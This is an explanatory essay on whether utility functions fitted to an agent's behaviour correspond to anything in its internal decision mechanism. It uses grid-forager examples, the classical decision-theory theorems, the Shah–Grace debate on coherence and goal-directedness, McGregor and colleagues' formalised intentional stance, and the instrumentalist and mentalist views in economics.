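# Whether as-if utility models of agents describe their internal decision processes

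## Acting as if maximising utility, and the mechanism behind the action

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often predict what an agent will do by identifying what it seems to want and assuming that it picks whichever action gets the most of that. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts, such as a shopper, a rat in a maze or a chess program. Researchers usually represent what the agent wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes they assume the agent prefers. An as-if utility model reproduces an agent's behaviour by treating the agent as maximising some utility function, without implying that the agent computes one. Similarly, a good billiard player makes the shots that a geometric calculation would produce, without doing the calculation.

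Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory works with expected utility. Take each outcome an action might lead to, multiply its utility by its probability given that action, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who leaves it at home either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry with free hands (utility 10), so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A walker who takes it stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. This is higher, so the model predicts that the walker takes the umbrella.

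The relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities matter, as well as their order. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a choice, so 32, 42 and 52 describe the walker just as well as 0, 5 and 10. A search for utilities inside a head could therefore find, at most, something with the right relative spacing, rather than the number 5 itself.

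An agent whose choices fit a utility model may not calculate utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people use expected utility theory only to predict choices, and it may do this correctly while being wrong about the psychology behind them. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half. A walker who habitually takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not will make the same choices as one who calculates expected utilities, even though the habit contains no utilities.

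### Policy and mechanism

An agent's policy is the complete rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, however that rule is implemented. Its mechanism is the set of internal states and causal steps that produce the policy. In this one decision, the two walkers have the same policy but different mechanisms.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally distinguishes an agent's behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. The behaviour is the "agent function", or policy, which maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action. The paper describes this function as entirely abstract. The agent program is concrete and runs on a particular machine. At each time step, it takes in a percept, updates its internal state and outputs an action, or nothing if it is still computing. Running the program on every possible percept sequence and noting the actions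 gives the agent function that the program implements.

It is hard to infer an algorithm from the function it computes, because many algorithms compute the same function. *Behavior versus structure*, a short note from agent-foundations research, illustrates this with arithmetic and sorting. The expressions x + x and 2x give the same output for every input but use different operations. Quicksort and bubblesort turn any list into the same sorted list through quite different sequences of comparisons. Infinitely many algorithms compute any computable function, so someone who knows only the function knows very little about which algorithm is running.

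Suppose an observer has an agent's policy, or a sample of it, and has found a utility function whose maximisation reproduces it. The question is whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that function. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws the matching distinction for goals. Behavioural goal-directedness depends roughly on whether treating the system as a rational agent predicts what it does. Mechanistic goal-directedness concerns how the agent represents the goal and uses it.

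### Three foragers on a grid

In this example, a forager is on a five-by-five grid with food in the top right corner. It can step up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The following three programs could each drive it.

- **The table** has one entry per cell. In the food's corner the entry is "stay", elsewhere in the right-hand column it is "up", and in all other cells it is "right". The program looks up the forager's cell and issues the entry. It takes no input about the food.
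- **The rule** reads the food's position from a sensor. If the food is in another column, the forager steps sideways toward that column. Once the columns match, it steps up or down toward the food.
- **The planner** holds a map of the open cells and a goal, the cell where its sensor last located the food. It searches the map for paths to the goal, scores each path as ten minus the number of steps, and issues the first step of the best one. Among tied paths it favours sideways steps. Then it searches again from the new cell.

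With the food in its corner and no obstacles, the three programs produce the same step in each of the 25 cells. From the bottom left corner, each forager goes four cells right and then four cells up. An observer of any one forager can fit the utility function "ten minus the number of steps taken to reach the food", which will predict its behaviour well but not completely. In 16 of the cells, stepping right and stepping up are equally good, so the observer has to add that this forager goes right first.

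If we move the food to the top left corner and start the forager at the bottom left, the table sends the forager right and then up to the corner where the food used to be, and it stops there. The rule and the planner both send it straight up to the food.

If we put the food back and wall off the third cell of the bottom row, the rule moves the forager one cell to the right and then pushes it against the wall indefinitely, because the food still lies to the right. The table does the same. The planner, which has the wall on its map, still gets the forager to the food in eight steps. A patch could make the rule sidestep a single blocked cell, but any rule that only steps toward the food will fail when the way around an obstacle begins with a step away from the food.

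Strictly, the three programs never had the same policy, because they agreed on 25 situations and a policy covers every possible one. A larger table could match the planner everywhere if it had one entry for every combination of forager position, food position and wall layout, each copied from what the planner does there. With 25 cells for the forager, 24 for the food and 23 others that may each be open or blocked, the table would need 25 × 24 × 2²³ entries, or about five billion. Apart from response time, no behavioural test on this grid could distinguish this table from the planner. The table's enormous length may be a reason to doubt that the forager uses it, but that length doesn't appear in the forager's behaviour.

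*Behavior versus structure* claims that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, "whereas having agent-like structure does imply generalized agent-like behavior". The grid example supports the first claim. The second is too strong as it stands, because a planner whose map isn't updated when the wall goes up will drive its forager into the wall, just as the rule does.

Psychologists have long run both tests on real animals, starting with Edward Tolman's experiments on rats in mazes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) recasts his tasks as grid worlds in which either a reward appears somewhere new or a barrier blocks the learned route. A learner that only stores long-run values for each position cannot adjust until it has walked the new routes. A learner that recomputes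 values from a model of the maze adjusts on the first trial. A third kind of learner uses a "successor representation", which stores, for each position, how much time the agent can expect to spend in each other position. It can adapt at once when the reward changes and still fail many tasks where the routes change. Russek and colleagues also simulated versions that update their stored quantities by replaying past experience between moves, and these can adapt to more of these route changes. Passing both tests therefore rules out the simplest mechanisms but does not show that an animal searches a map at the moment of choice.

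Failure is ambiguous too. When the rule leaves its forager stuck at the wall, an observer might conclude that food was never the goal, or that it was the goal but the forager lacked the means to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that consistent failure by language-model agents navigating grids may likewise reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. This is partly why they examine internal states as well as actions.

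### Three senses of "in the agent"

People who say that a utility function is "in" an agent can mean at least three things, and the foragers come apart on them.

The weakest claim is that the utility function is *recoverable from behaviour*, meaning that an observer can compute it from the policy alone. This is true of all three programs, including the 25-entry table, so it doesn't show how a program works internally. Behaviour also leaves the content of the function partly open, since "ten minus steps to the food" and "ten minus steps to the top right corner" make identical predictions until the food moves. After that, only the corner version fits the table, and it fits perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the same problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using the example of a mouse that heads for cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or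 an end to hunger, and a few observations will rarely show which.

A utility function is *decodable* when an observer can read it from the agent's internal states, whether or not the agent uses it. For example, we could add a gauge to the 25-entry table, a memory register that always shows ten minus the number of steps to the food and that no other part of the program reads. An observer could then easily read the utility of the forager's position from the gauge, but deleting the gauge would not change how the forager moves.

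Decodability requires a limit on how much computation the observer may use. Without one, an observer could trace the entries of the plain table to where they all lead, write down a utility function and call it decoded, despite having only inferred it from the policy. For these small programs, a sensible limit is that the observer may read a register or add two of them together. Where to set the limit for brains and neural networks is disputed.

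In the strongest sense, the utility function is *causally used*, meaning that it is present in the agent's internal states and changing it there changes the agent's choices in the way its content predicts. The planner meets this standard. If we overwrite its goal with the top left corner, the forager walks there although the food has not moved. If we change the scoring so that crossing the third cell of the bottom row counts as five steps instead of one, the forager detours around that cell although nothing blocks it.

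The rule is harder to classify. It computes how many columns and rows away the food is, and on an open grid the sum is the number of steps left, so the utility of the forager's position is decodable. If someone alters the sensor reading, the forager walks to wherever the false reading puts the food, which shows that the rule causally uses the food's position. But the rule does not use a utility function, because nothing in it scores one possible outcome against another, and it contains no number that someone could raise to make the forager avoid a cell or accept a longer route. Finding a goal's position inside an agent and showing that it steers the agent is therefore not enough to establish that the agent contains a utility function, since where a goal lies is different information from how good each outcome is.

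| Program | Recoverable from behaviour | Decodable | Causally used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | No | No |
| Table with idle gauge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule | Yes, on open grids | Yes, by adding two distances | No; only the food's position is |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The behavioural tests don't separate agents that use a utility function from those that don't. A forager might store a number for each cell, ten minus the steps from there to the food, and always move to the neighbouring cell with the highest number. These numbers causally affect its choices, since if one is raised, the forager heads for that cell when it comes within reach. But the forager lacks the flexibility people associate with having an inner valuation. When the food moves, it goes to the wrong corner, just as the table-driven forager does, until something updates its numbers.

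### Utility outside the agent

A utility function can also lie outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian define utility on state histories, meaning the whole course of events in the environment, and say that it "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment". The utility function defines the designer's problem, and they add that some agents may represent it explicitly, "but this is by no means required".

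Their formal definitions build this in. The value of a program is the value of the agent function it implements, and the value of an agent function is the utility of the history it generates:

V(program) = V(agent function) = U(history)

A designer wants the food found quickly and scores each run as ten minus the number of steps. All three original programs score 2 from the far corner of the open grid. The giant table and the planner must tie in every layout because they share an agent function and the score depends on nothing else. High performance on U therefore does not by itself show that a program contains a copy of U.

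Russell and Subramanian also prove that the best possible program can lack any such copy. They consider an automated mail sorter that must route each letter to a bin before a deadline. The designer has several decision procedures to choose from, each with a running time and a quality (the expected utility of acting on its recommendation). When the deadline is fixed and known, an optimal program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Suppose the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program is the five-second procedure on its own. That procedure could be a neural network that turns an image of an address into a bin number. The designer used the utility function to choose the procedure, but the machine can sort letters without representing how good any outcome is.

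A goal can also lie partly outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that the environment helps determine an agent's goal. In the terms used here, a utility function over yellow things might be causally used in this mouse, while one over cheese would only be recoverable from behaviour, and only where the yellow things are cheese.

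An agent with an explicit utility does not necessarily behave as if maximising it. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Its evaluations of final outcomes determine its moves, but it plays terribly under tournament rules because it ignores the clock. It may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose the right move, so it loses on time.

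## How easily a utility function can be fitted to behaviour

Fitting a utility function to an agent is informative only if the attempt could have failed. The possibility of failure depends on what the observer knows about the agent and what the utility function can assign numbers to. The classical theorems of decision theory assume that the observer knows a great deal about the agent, and they rule out a utility function for some agents. But an observer who knows only the agent's behaviour, and can describe outcomes in any way, can fit a utility function to anything that acts.

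### What the classical theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, proved the best-known result in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
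3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers any lottery that offers some chance of L to one that offers the same chance of M and is otherwise identical.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some utility function U reproduces its ranking:

L is at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

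The function is almost unique. A second function V gives the same ranking only if V = aU + b, where a is positive. This is the rescaling that left the umbrella carrier's choices unchanged.

The continuity axiom lets an observer assign numbers to outcomes. The observer gives the wet walk a utility of 0 and the dry walk with free hands 10, then looks for the gamble between those two that the walker finds exactly as good as carrying an umbrella for certain. Carrying the umbrella gets 5 if that gamble is fifty-fifty, and about 3.3 if it gives a one-in-three chance of the dry walk with free hands. The independence axiom lets the observer use these utilities in larger lotteries, because replacing an outcome with its matching gamble doesn't change how the walker ranks them.

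Real people break these axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. For an expected-utility maximiser, the first preference requires

0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U(nothing)

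and the second requires the reverse. No utilities for the three sums satisfy both, so these people have no utility function over amounts of money.

The theorem starts from the agent's complete ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes. Even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries, and the walker will face very few of them. An observed choice is also weaker evidence than a stated preference, since someone who takes the umbrella may have been indifferent and picked at random.

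Worse, the observer has to know which lottery the walker thought was on offer. One walker hates carrying an umbrella, gives it a utility of only 2, and thinks the chance of rain is 0.9. Another gives it 5 and thinks the chance is 0.6. Both take an umbrella. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo, 2025) cites this circularity as a reason for not starting from preferences at all: nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the agent's beliefs, or infer beliefs without knowing what the agent values.

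In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an even richer input, a ranking of acts. An act is a rule that gives a consequence for each state the world might be in. Probabilities can be inferred from the ranking. For example, a walker who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than heads. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it fixes a single probability distribution over states and a utility function over consequences that is again unique up to rescaling. But the walker has to rank every assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that keeps the walker dry with free hands in a downpour. The probabilities and utilities are also unique only among expected-utility models. The philosopher Lyle Zynda reproduced the same rankings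 with different degrees of belief and a different decision rule.

### Choosing the outcomes to fit the agent

An observer can fit a utility function to the Allais chooser's behaviour by describing the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million might be worse than ending up with nothing after losing a long shot. If these count as two outcomes, each with its own utility, the inequalities no longer conflict.

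*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up in the same place with less money. The traveller may have wanted to be in Paris for a while, so the trip need not reveal inconsistent preferences, even though it looks like the circular trading that decision theorists use to expose them.

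With no limit on this kind of redescription, the fit becomes automatic. Let the utility function range over complete histories of what the agent observes and does, and define it as follows:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the agent's policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

The expected utility of any way of behaving is then the probability that it never departs from the agent's policy, so the policy itself scores 1, the maximum. Grace applies this to a creature that lies twitching on the ground. The creature maximises a function that gives 1 for making exactly the twitch it does make in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. Even more simply, one could say that the creature is indifferent between all outcomes, since any behaviour maximises a constant function. The table-driven forager on the grid also scores 1 as it walks to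 the corner where the food used to be.

This 1-and-0 function is a legitimate von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because ranking lotteries by its expected value satisfies all four axioms. It also implies some strange rankings, such as indifference between a single misplaced twitch followed by a lifetime of food and the same twitch followed by starvation, since both score 0. Observers can't check this, because the creature never misplaces a twitch. The theorem's near-uniqueness result doesn't solve the problem, because it requires the full ranking and behaviour reveals only the top of it.

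### Wrapping a program in a utility function

The 1-and-0 function would usually be enormous if written out history by history. A programmer can avoid listing every history by building the function from the agent's own program. The new program runs the original on the history so far to find the action the original would output. It scores that action 1 and all others 0, then outputs the action with the highest score.

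The wrapped program behaves as the original did, apart from running more slowly, and it picks the highest-utility action at every step. The added instructions for scoring and comparing are the same whatever program goes inside, so they add a fixed number of bits, c:

length of wrapped program = length of original program + c

The shortest utility-maximising program for a policy is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest program of any kind, where c is the length of the wrapper. If the program is a million bits long and the wrapper a few hundred, the difference is negligible. Anyone who claims that utility models of complicated agents must be unwieldy needs a reason to exclude models built this way.

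Critics reply that somebody has to know what the agent does before labelling it with a 1, so the label cannot have guided the agent's choice. This objection holds for a function that an observer writes down after watching the agent. An observer who sees a forager step right and gives that step a 1 has learned nothing about what the forager will do in the next cell.

The objection is only half right about the wrapper. The wrapper does yield predictions in advance, because it runs the original program first. But all of those predictions come from the original program, and deleting the scoring step would not change them.

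A robot could run a wrapped program, and the scores would then help cause its actions. Changing a 0 to a 2, for example, would make the robot take the other action. But the scores contain no information about where an action leads. To send the robot somewhere new, an engineer would have to work out the route separately and change the scores at each step along it.

### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

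The 1-and-0 function matters in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Several *coherence arguments* support expected utility theory by showing that an agent that departs from it must be following a dominated strategy, as Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. This means that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Grace describes a line of thought which concludes that advanced AI will therefore tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

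Shah argues that a system is not goal-directed merely because its behaviour maximises a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a published reply, summarises the argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The reply accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between von Neumann–Morgenstern coherence and goal-directedness.

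Shah uses "goal-directed" in its intuitive sense. Grace uses it for behaviour such as acting similarly across situations and accumulating resources, but not for twitching to produce an exact history of twitches or placidly choosing whichever option is labelled "A".

Grace accepts that any behaviour could come from a coherent agent, but she argues that coherence can still inform our expectations, because an argument can make some behaviour much less probable without ruling it out. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, which do not change when an observer invents a utility function that makes it look coherent.

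Her main example is an AI assistant that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer can make these choices coherent by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to the sales program, or wants this exact sequence of purchases. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently across comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

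The assistant's designers might also correct it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace expects such corrections to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise change it little. For example, an agent that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She thinks these corrections will usually make agents more goal-directed, because a settled exchange rate wastes less.

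Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. She concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Grace's reply works only if preferences exist inside the agent, separately from its behaviour. She defends this with an example of two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together, and in the other, a couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. The example is a persuasive case for looking inside the agent, but it doesn't help an observer who can see only the stationary cars, so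 Shah's point about what a fitted utility function can prove still holds.

### Every policy is optimal for something

The observer in the street has seen only one stretch of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that even someone who knew the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, couldn't tell from it whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

They express mathematically a simplified version of the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In their setup, a theorist knows the policy of a robot that someone else designed for an unknown purpose. Time is discrete, and the robot has finitely many possible sensor values and actions.

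McGregor and colleagues represent the robot's policy as a *transducer*, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule for which transducer it becomes after each output and input. For example, a thermostat that is off is a transducer that outputs "off" with probability 1, and after a cold reading it becomes one that outputs "on". The definition leaves out internal parts, so two programs that always behave alike are the same transducer.

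The theorist's guess about the robot's mind is also a transducer, called a *teleo-environment*, but it takes in the robot's actions and puts out sensor values, along with a signal that marks each step as a success or not. The robot receives the sensor values but never the success signal. A teleo-environment combines a belief about how the world responds to actions with the goal of achieving success at least once. It does not have to resemble the robot's real surroundings.

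To score a policy π against a teleo-environment ε, the theorist couples them. Both produce an output at the same moment, and each then changes according to what it put out and what it received. The score is the probability that success ever occurs:

S(π, ε) = P(first success at step 1) + P(first success at step 2) + …

The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy scores higher. The theorist may then attribute ε to the robot, since the robot acts just as an ideally rational agent with that belief and goal would.

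A utility function is very easy to fit to behaviour if the theorist can attribute false beliefs to the agent. When the table-driven forager walks to the empty corner, its behaviour is optimal for a teleo-environment in which the food is still there and may vanish at any moment, so hurrying is worthwhile. The theorist only has to suppose that the forager believes it is in that environment.

An attribution of this kind is possible for every system. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy scores zero there and is therefore optimal, just as all behaviour maximises a constant utility function.

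A stricter requirement is that the robot's policy be the only optimal one given the attributed belief and goal, so that anyone who knew them could deduce what the robot will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment built around the policy. As long as the robot has done exactly what the policy prescribes, the environment sends it a random sensor value at each step and signals success with probability 3/4. After the first departure, it turns into the doom environment. A robot that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. A robot that is certain to depart at the third step gets three chances of success and fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. A later departure reduces the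 chance of success by less, but always reduces it. The chance of success at each step has to stay below 1 because, once success was certain, departing from the policy would no longer lower the robot's score. The sensor values are random so that the environment tests the policy in every situation.

The reverse direction holds because choosing at random between courses of action averages their chances of success. Suppose a robot flips a fair coin between two courses of action that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. It succeeds with probability 0.6, so always taking the first would have been better. If the two were equally good, the robot would tie with one that always took the first, so in neither case is flipping the coin the only best policy.

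McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If agents are defined as systems that behave optimally for some goal, the only behavioural feature an observer could use to identify them is determinism, which a falling rock also has. Bayesian methods for telling agents from devices must therefore start with assumptions about what each class contains.

The attributions also vary far more than in the classical theorems, where the utility functions differ only by rescaling. For the same policy, one teleo-environment might contain food in a corner and another only the threat of doom for a wrong step. An attribution also leaves out the form in which an agent holds a belief. McGregor and colleagues give the example of believing that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework treats these as the same belief,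 although an agent that had to do the multiplication might be slow or make mistakes.

Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as the robot learns does not rule out the silly attributions. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, the rest of the policy after a step is always optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the odd requirement that the robot reason as though it has not yet succeeded.

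Suppose the robot's first step leads to success and then to world X with probability 0.9, and otherwise to world Y without success. The robot cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The robot should choose B even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already achieved its goal. McGregor and colleagues also show how to rewrite any attribution so that success can happen only once, after which ordinary Bayesian updating works. Even a threat-of-doom attribution can therefore be rewritten to describe a rational learner.

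### What limited memory changes

These results compare a policy with all possible policies. Real agents have limited memory, and the results change when a policy is compared only with others that have the same limit. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a classic problem in decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. The driver has no memory, so cannot tell whether they have already passed an exit, and must continue with the same probability p at each one.

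The driver succeeds by continuing once and then exiting. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, this happens with probability p × (1 − p). Always continuing and always exiting both fail every time. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to randomise with p = 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who could remember passing one exit could succeed every time without randomising.

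The driver's supposed beliefs also fail to update. A rational learner who had passed the first exit would conclude that the next exit is the right one and take it, but this driver flips the coin again. A theorist can still attribute to the driver the goal of leaving at the second exit, but not a belief that tracks progress toward it.

The failure also occurs with deterministic policies. McGregor and colleagues construct a task for a machine with *n* memory states. The machine must open with a special move, then keep repeating whichever of *n* sensor values it last received. It needs all *n* states to remember the sensor values, but must give up one to produce the opening move. Its best policy is deterministic, yet after the opening, that policy is no longer the best available for the rest of the task. An observer who knew the machine's memory limit could explain its mistakes, but the limit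 is a fact about mechanism that the observer would have to learn from something other than the machine's behaviour.

### Restricting the utility function

The claim that an agent maximises utility is informative when it rules out some possible behaviour. One way to make it do so is to restrict the utility function's domain, meaning what it may assign numbers to.

Suppose a forager walks endlessly around a block of four cells. If utility can depend on both the cell and the step the forager takes from it, an observer can assign 1 to each step of the circuit and 0 to all others, which makes circling the uniquely best policy. If utility depends only on the cell the forager occupies, and the forager maximises the sum of utility over time with later steps counting for less, no utility function can make circling uniquely best. At least one of the four cells has a utility as high as any of the others,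 and on reaching it the forager would do at least as well by staying there.

But the observer has to justify restricting the function's domain. A person who walks laps of a park may have a sensible goal that a utility function over locations cannot express. An observer who ruled out the Paris traveller's wish to visit and return would misunderstand the traveller. Restricting the domain is therefore a hypothesis about what the agent could care about.

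The other option is to limit the complexity of the utility function itself. Limiting the length of the whole model would not rule out a wrapper, whose utility function contains the agent's entire program. By contrast, a utility function such as "ten minus the number of steps to the food" stays short however long the program is.

Such a limit can exclude almost every table. With five possible entries for each of 25 cells, a forager has 5²⁵ possible tables, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and each has a 1-and-0 function that fits it. Suppose instead that the only functions allowed have the form "ten minus the number of steps to cell X", with a fixed rule that breaks ties in favour of sideways steps. There are 25 such functions, one for each choice of X, and each fits a different table. Only about one random table in 10¹⁶ would match any of them, so a match is good evidence that something has organised the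 forager's behaviour around a destination.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no such limit and cannot rank one attribution above another. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail, and they suspect that such explanations could be excluded by considering the limits on an agent's cognition. A simplicity limit excludes them but doesn't reveal the mechanism, since one of the 25 matching tables belongs to the table-driven forager, which contains no utilities.

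## Whether a fitted utility function is a claim about the mind

The utility function that fits the table-driven forager matches nothing inside the forager. Whether this makes the function false depends on what its user meant to claim, and people who fit utility functions disagree about that. *Instrumentalists* use a utility function to predict choices and claim nothing about how the agent makes them. *Mentalists*, or realists, take it to describe beliefs and desires that the agent really has, so it is wrong if the agent has different ones or none. *Interpretivists* hold that an agent has a goal if attributing the goal to it reliably predicts what it does, so no further discovery about its internal workings could show that it lacked the goal.

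### Instrumentalism: predicting choices without describing minds

The billiard player example comes from "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk", a 1948 article by the economist Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. They suggest that an observer could predict an expert's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best path of each ball, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody thinks players do this. The predictions are reliable because anyone who couldn't somehow arrive at much the same shots would not be an expert.

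Friedman and Savage understood expected utility theory the same way. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2023) quotes their claim that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They added that the theory's validity does not depend on whether psychologists can find evidence of the calculation.

Friedman extended this to economics in general in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". In one of his examples, an observer can predict how leaves are arranged on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, given where its neighbours are. Leaves don't try to do anything, but Friedman thought economists should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions.

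The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The purpose of a model of choice is to predict choices.
2. Different mental processes can produce the same choices, and a model that predicts those choices does so equally well whichever process is at work.
3. Only success or failure at its purpose counts for or against a model.
4. Therefore, facts about mental processes cannot refute a utility function that predicts choices.

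The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer apply this conclusion to brain science in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They argue that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so evidence from neuroscience can't contradict the models. In their view, a utility function summarises choices, and only other choices count as evidence for or against it.

But people usually want predictions about situations they haven't yet observed, and these can depend on the mechanism. The utility function "ten minus the number of steps to the food" predicts the rule-driven forager's moves in all 25 cells of the open grid, then fails when someone builds a wall. Similarly, if a billiard hall installs bouncier cushions, the geometric model predicts that an expert who has been told about the change will adjust at once, but a player who relies on practised habits will miss for a while.

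An instrumentalist can reply that these failures are themselves behaviour, so an economist can notice them and change the model without studying anyone's mental processes. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, describes one such case, a dispute over surveys in which people demanded much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Defenders of standard theory suggested that respondents had no incentive to answer truthfully, or that the gap was an income effect, meaning a difference due to how well off each person was to begin with. Sugden and other behavioural economists ran experiments with real incentives and controls for income effects, and the gap remained. Based on these choices, they proposed that a preference between two bundles of goods also depends on a reference point, such as what the person already owns.

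This reply shows that choices can correct a utility model, but only after the model has failed. An observer who knew that the rule-driven forager had no map could have predicted, before anyone built the wall, that it would get stuck. If a model's purpose is to predict choices, evidence about the mechanism can show where the model is likely to fail, so the third premise is too strong.

A more modest defence, which doesn't need this premise, is that decision theory is more general if it leaves open what causes choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys. If "prefers A to B" means only that the agent does or would choose A over B, the theory covers all of these choosers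 as long as their choices are consistent.

Even Thoma's black-box account needs a little information about the agent's mind, because she accepts that the model must describe the options in a way that agrees with what the agent believes about them. Suppose someone who always chooses coffee over tea picks up a mug of tea, believing it is coffee. If the model lists the option as tea, the choice will appear inconsistent with the earlier ones, even though the person only had a false belief about the drink.

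### Mentalism: utilities as real states

Franz Dietrich, an economist, and Christian List, a philosopher, defend the opposite view. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, compare beliefs and preferences to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists also infer without observing them directly. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Scientists have good reason to believe in something they can't observe when their best theory of the evidence requires it.
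2. The best theories of human choice explain it by beliefs and preferences, and do not treat these as shorthand for the choices.
3. Therefore, economists should regard beliefs and preferences as real, and should accept any evidence that bears on them.

In support, Dietrich and List cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of *behaviourism*, the attempt to do psychology without mental states. Children learning to talk make certain grammatical mistakes and hardly ever make others, although the words could be combined in those ways too. This is hard to explain if children only associate stimuli with responses by trial and error, and easier if they have some innate capacity for processing language. Dietrich and List think economists give up explanations of this kind when they treat preferences as redescriptions of choices.

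Mentalism does not imply that any particular fitted utility function is correct. It makes such a function easier to refute, because a mentalist who found only a lookup table inside the forager would say the forager never had those utilities.

Behavioural economists have often called for *process models*, which are meant to capture the steps that lead to a choice. Moscati cites Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, who hold that the final test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the causes of behaviour. Some neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring the brain, go further and want to explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. Dietrich and List, who are *functionalists*, reject this. They think a state is a preference because of the part it plays in producing choices, whatever tissue or circuitry plays that part.

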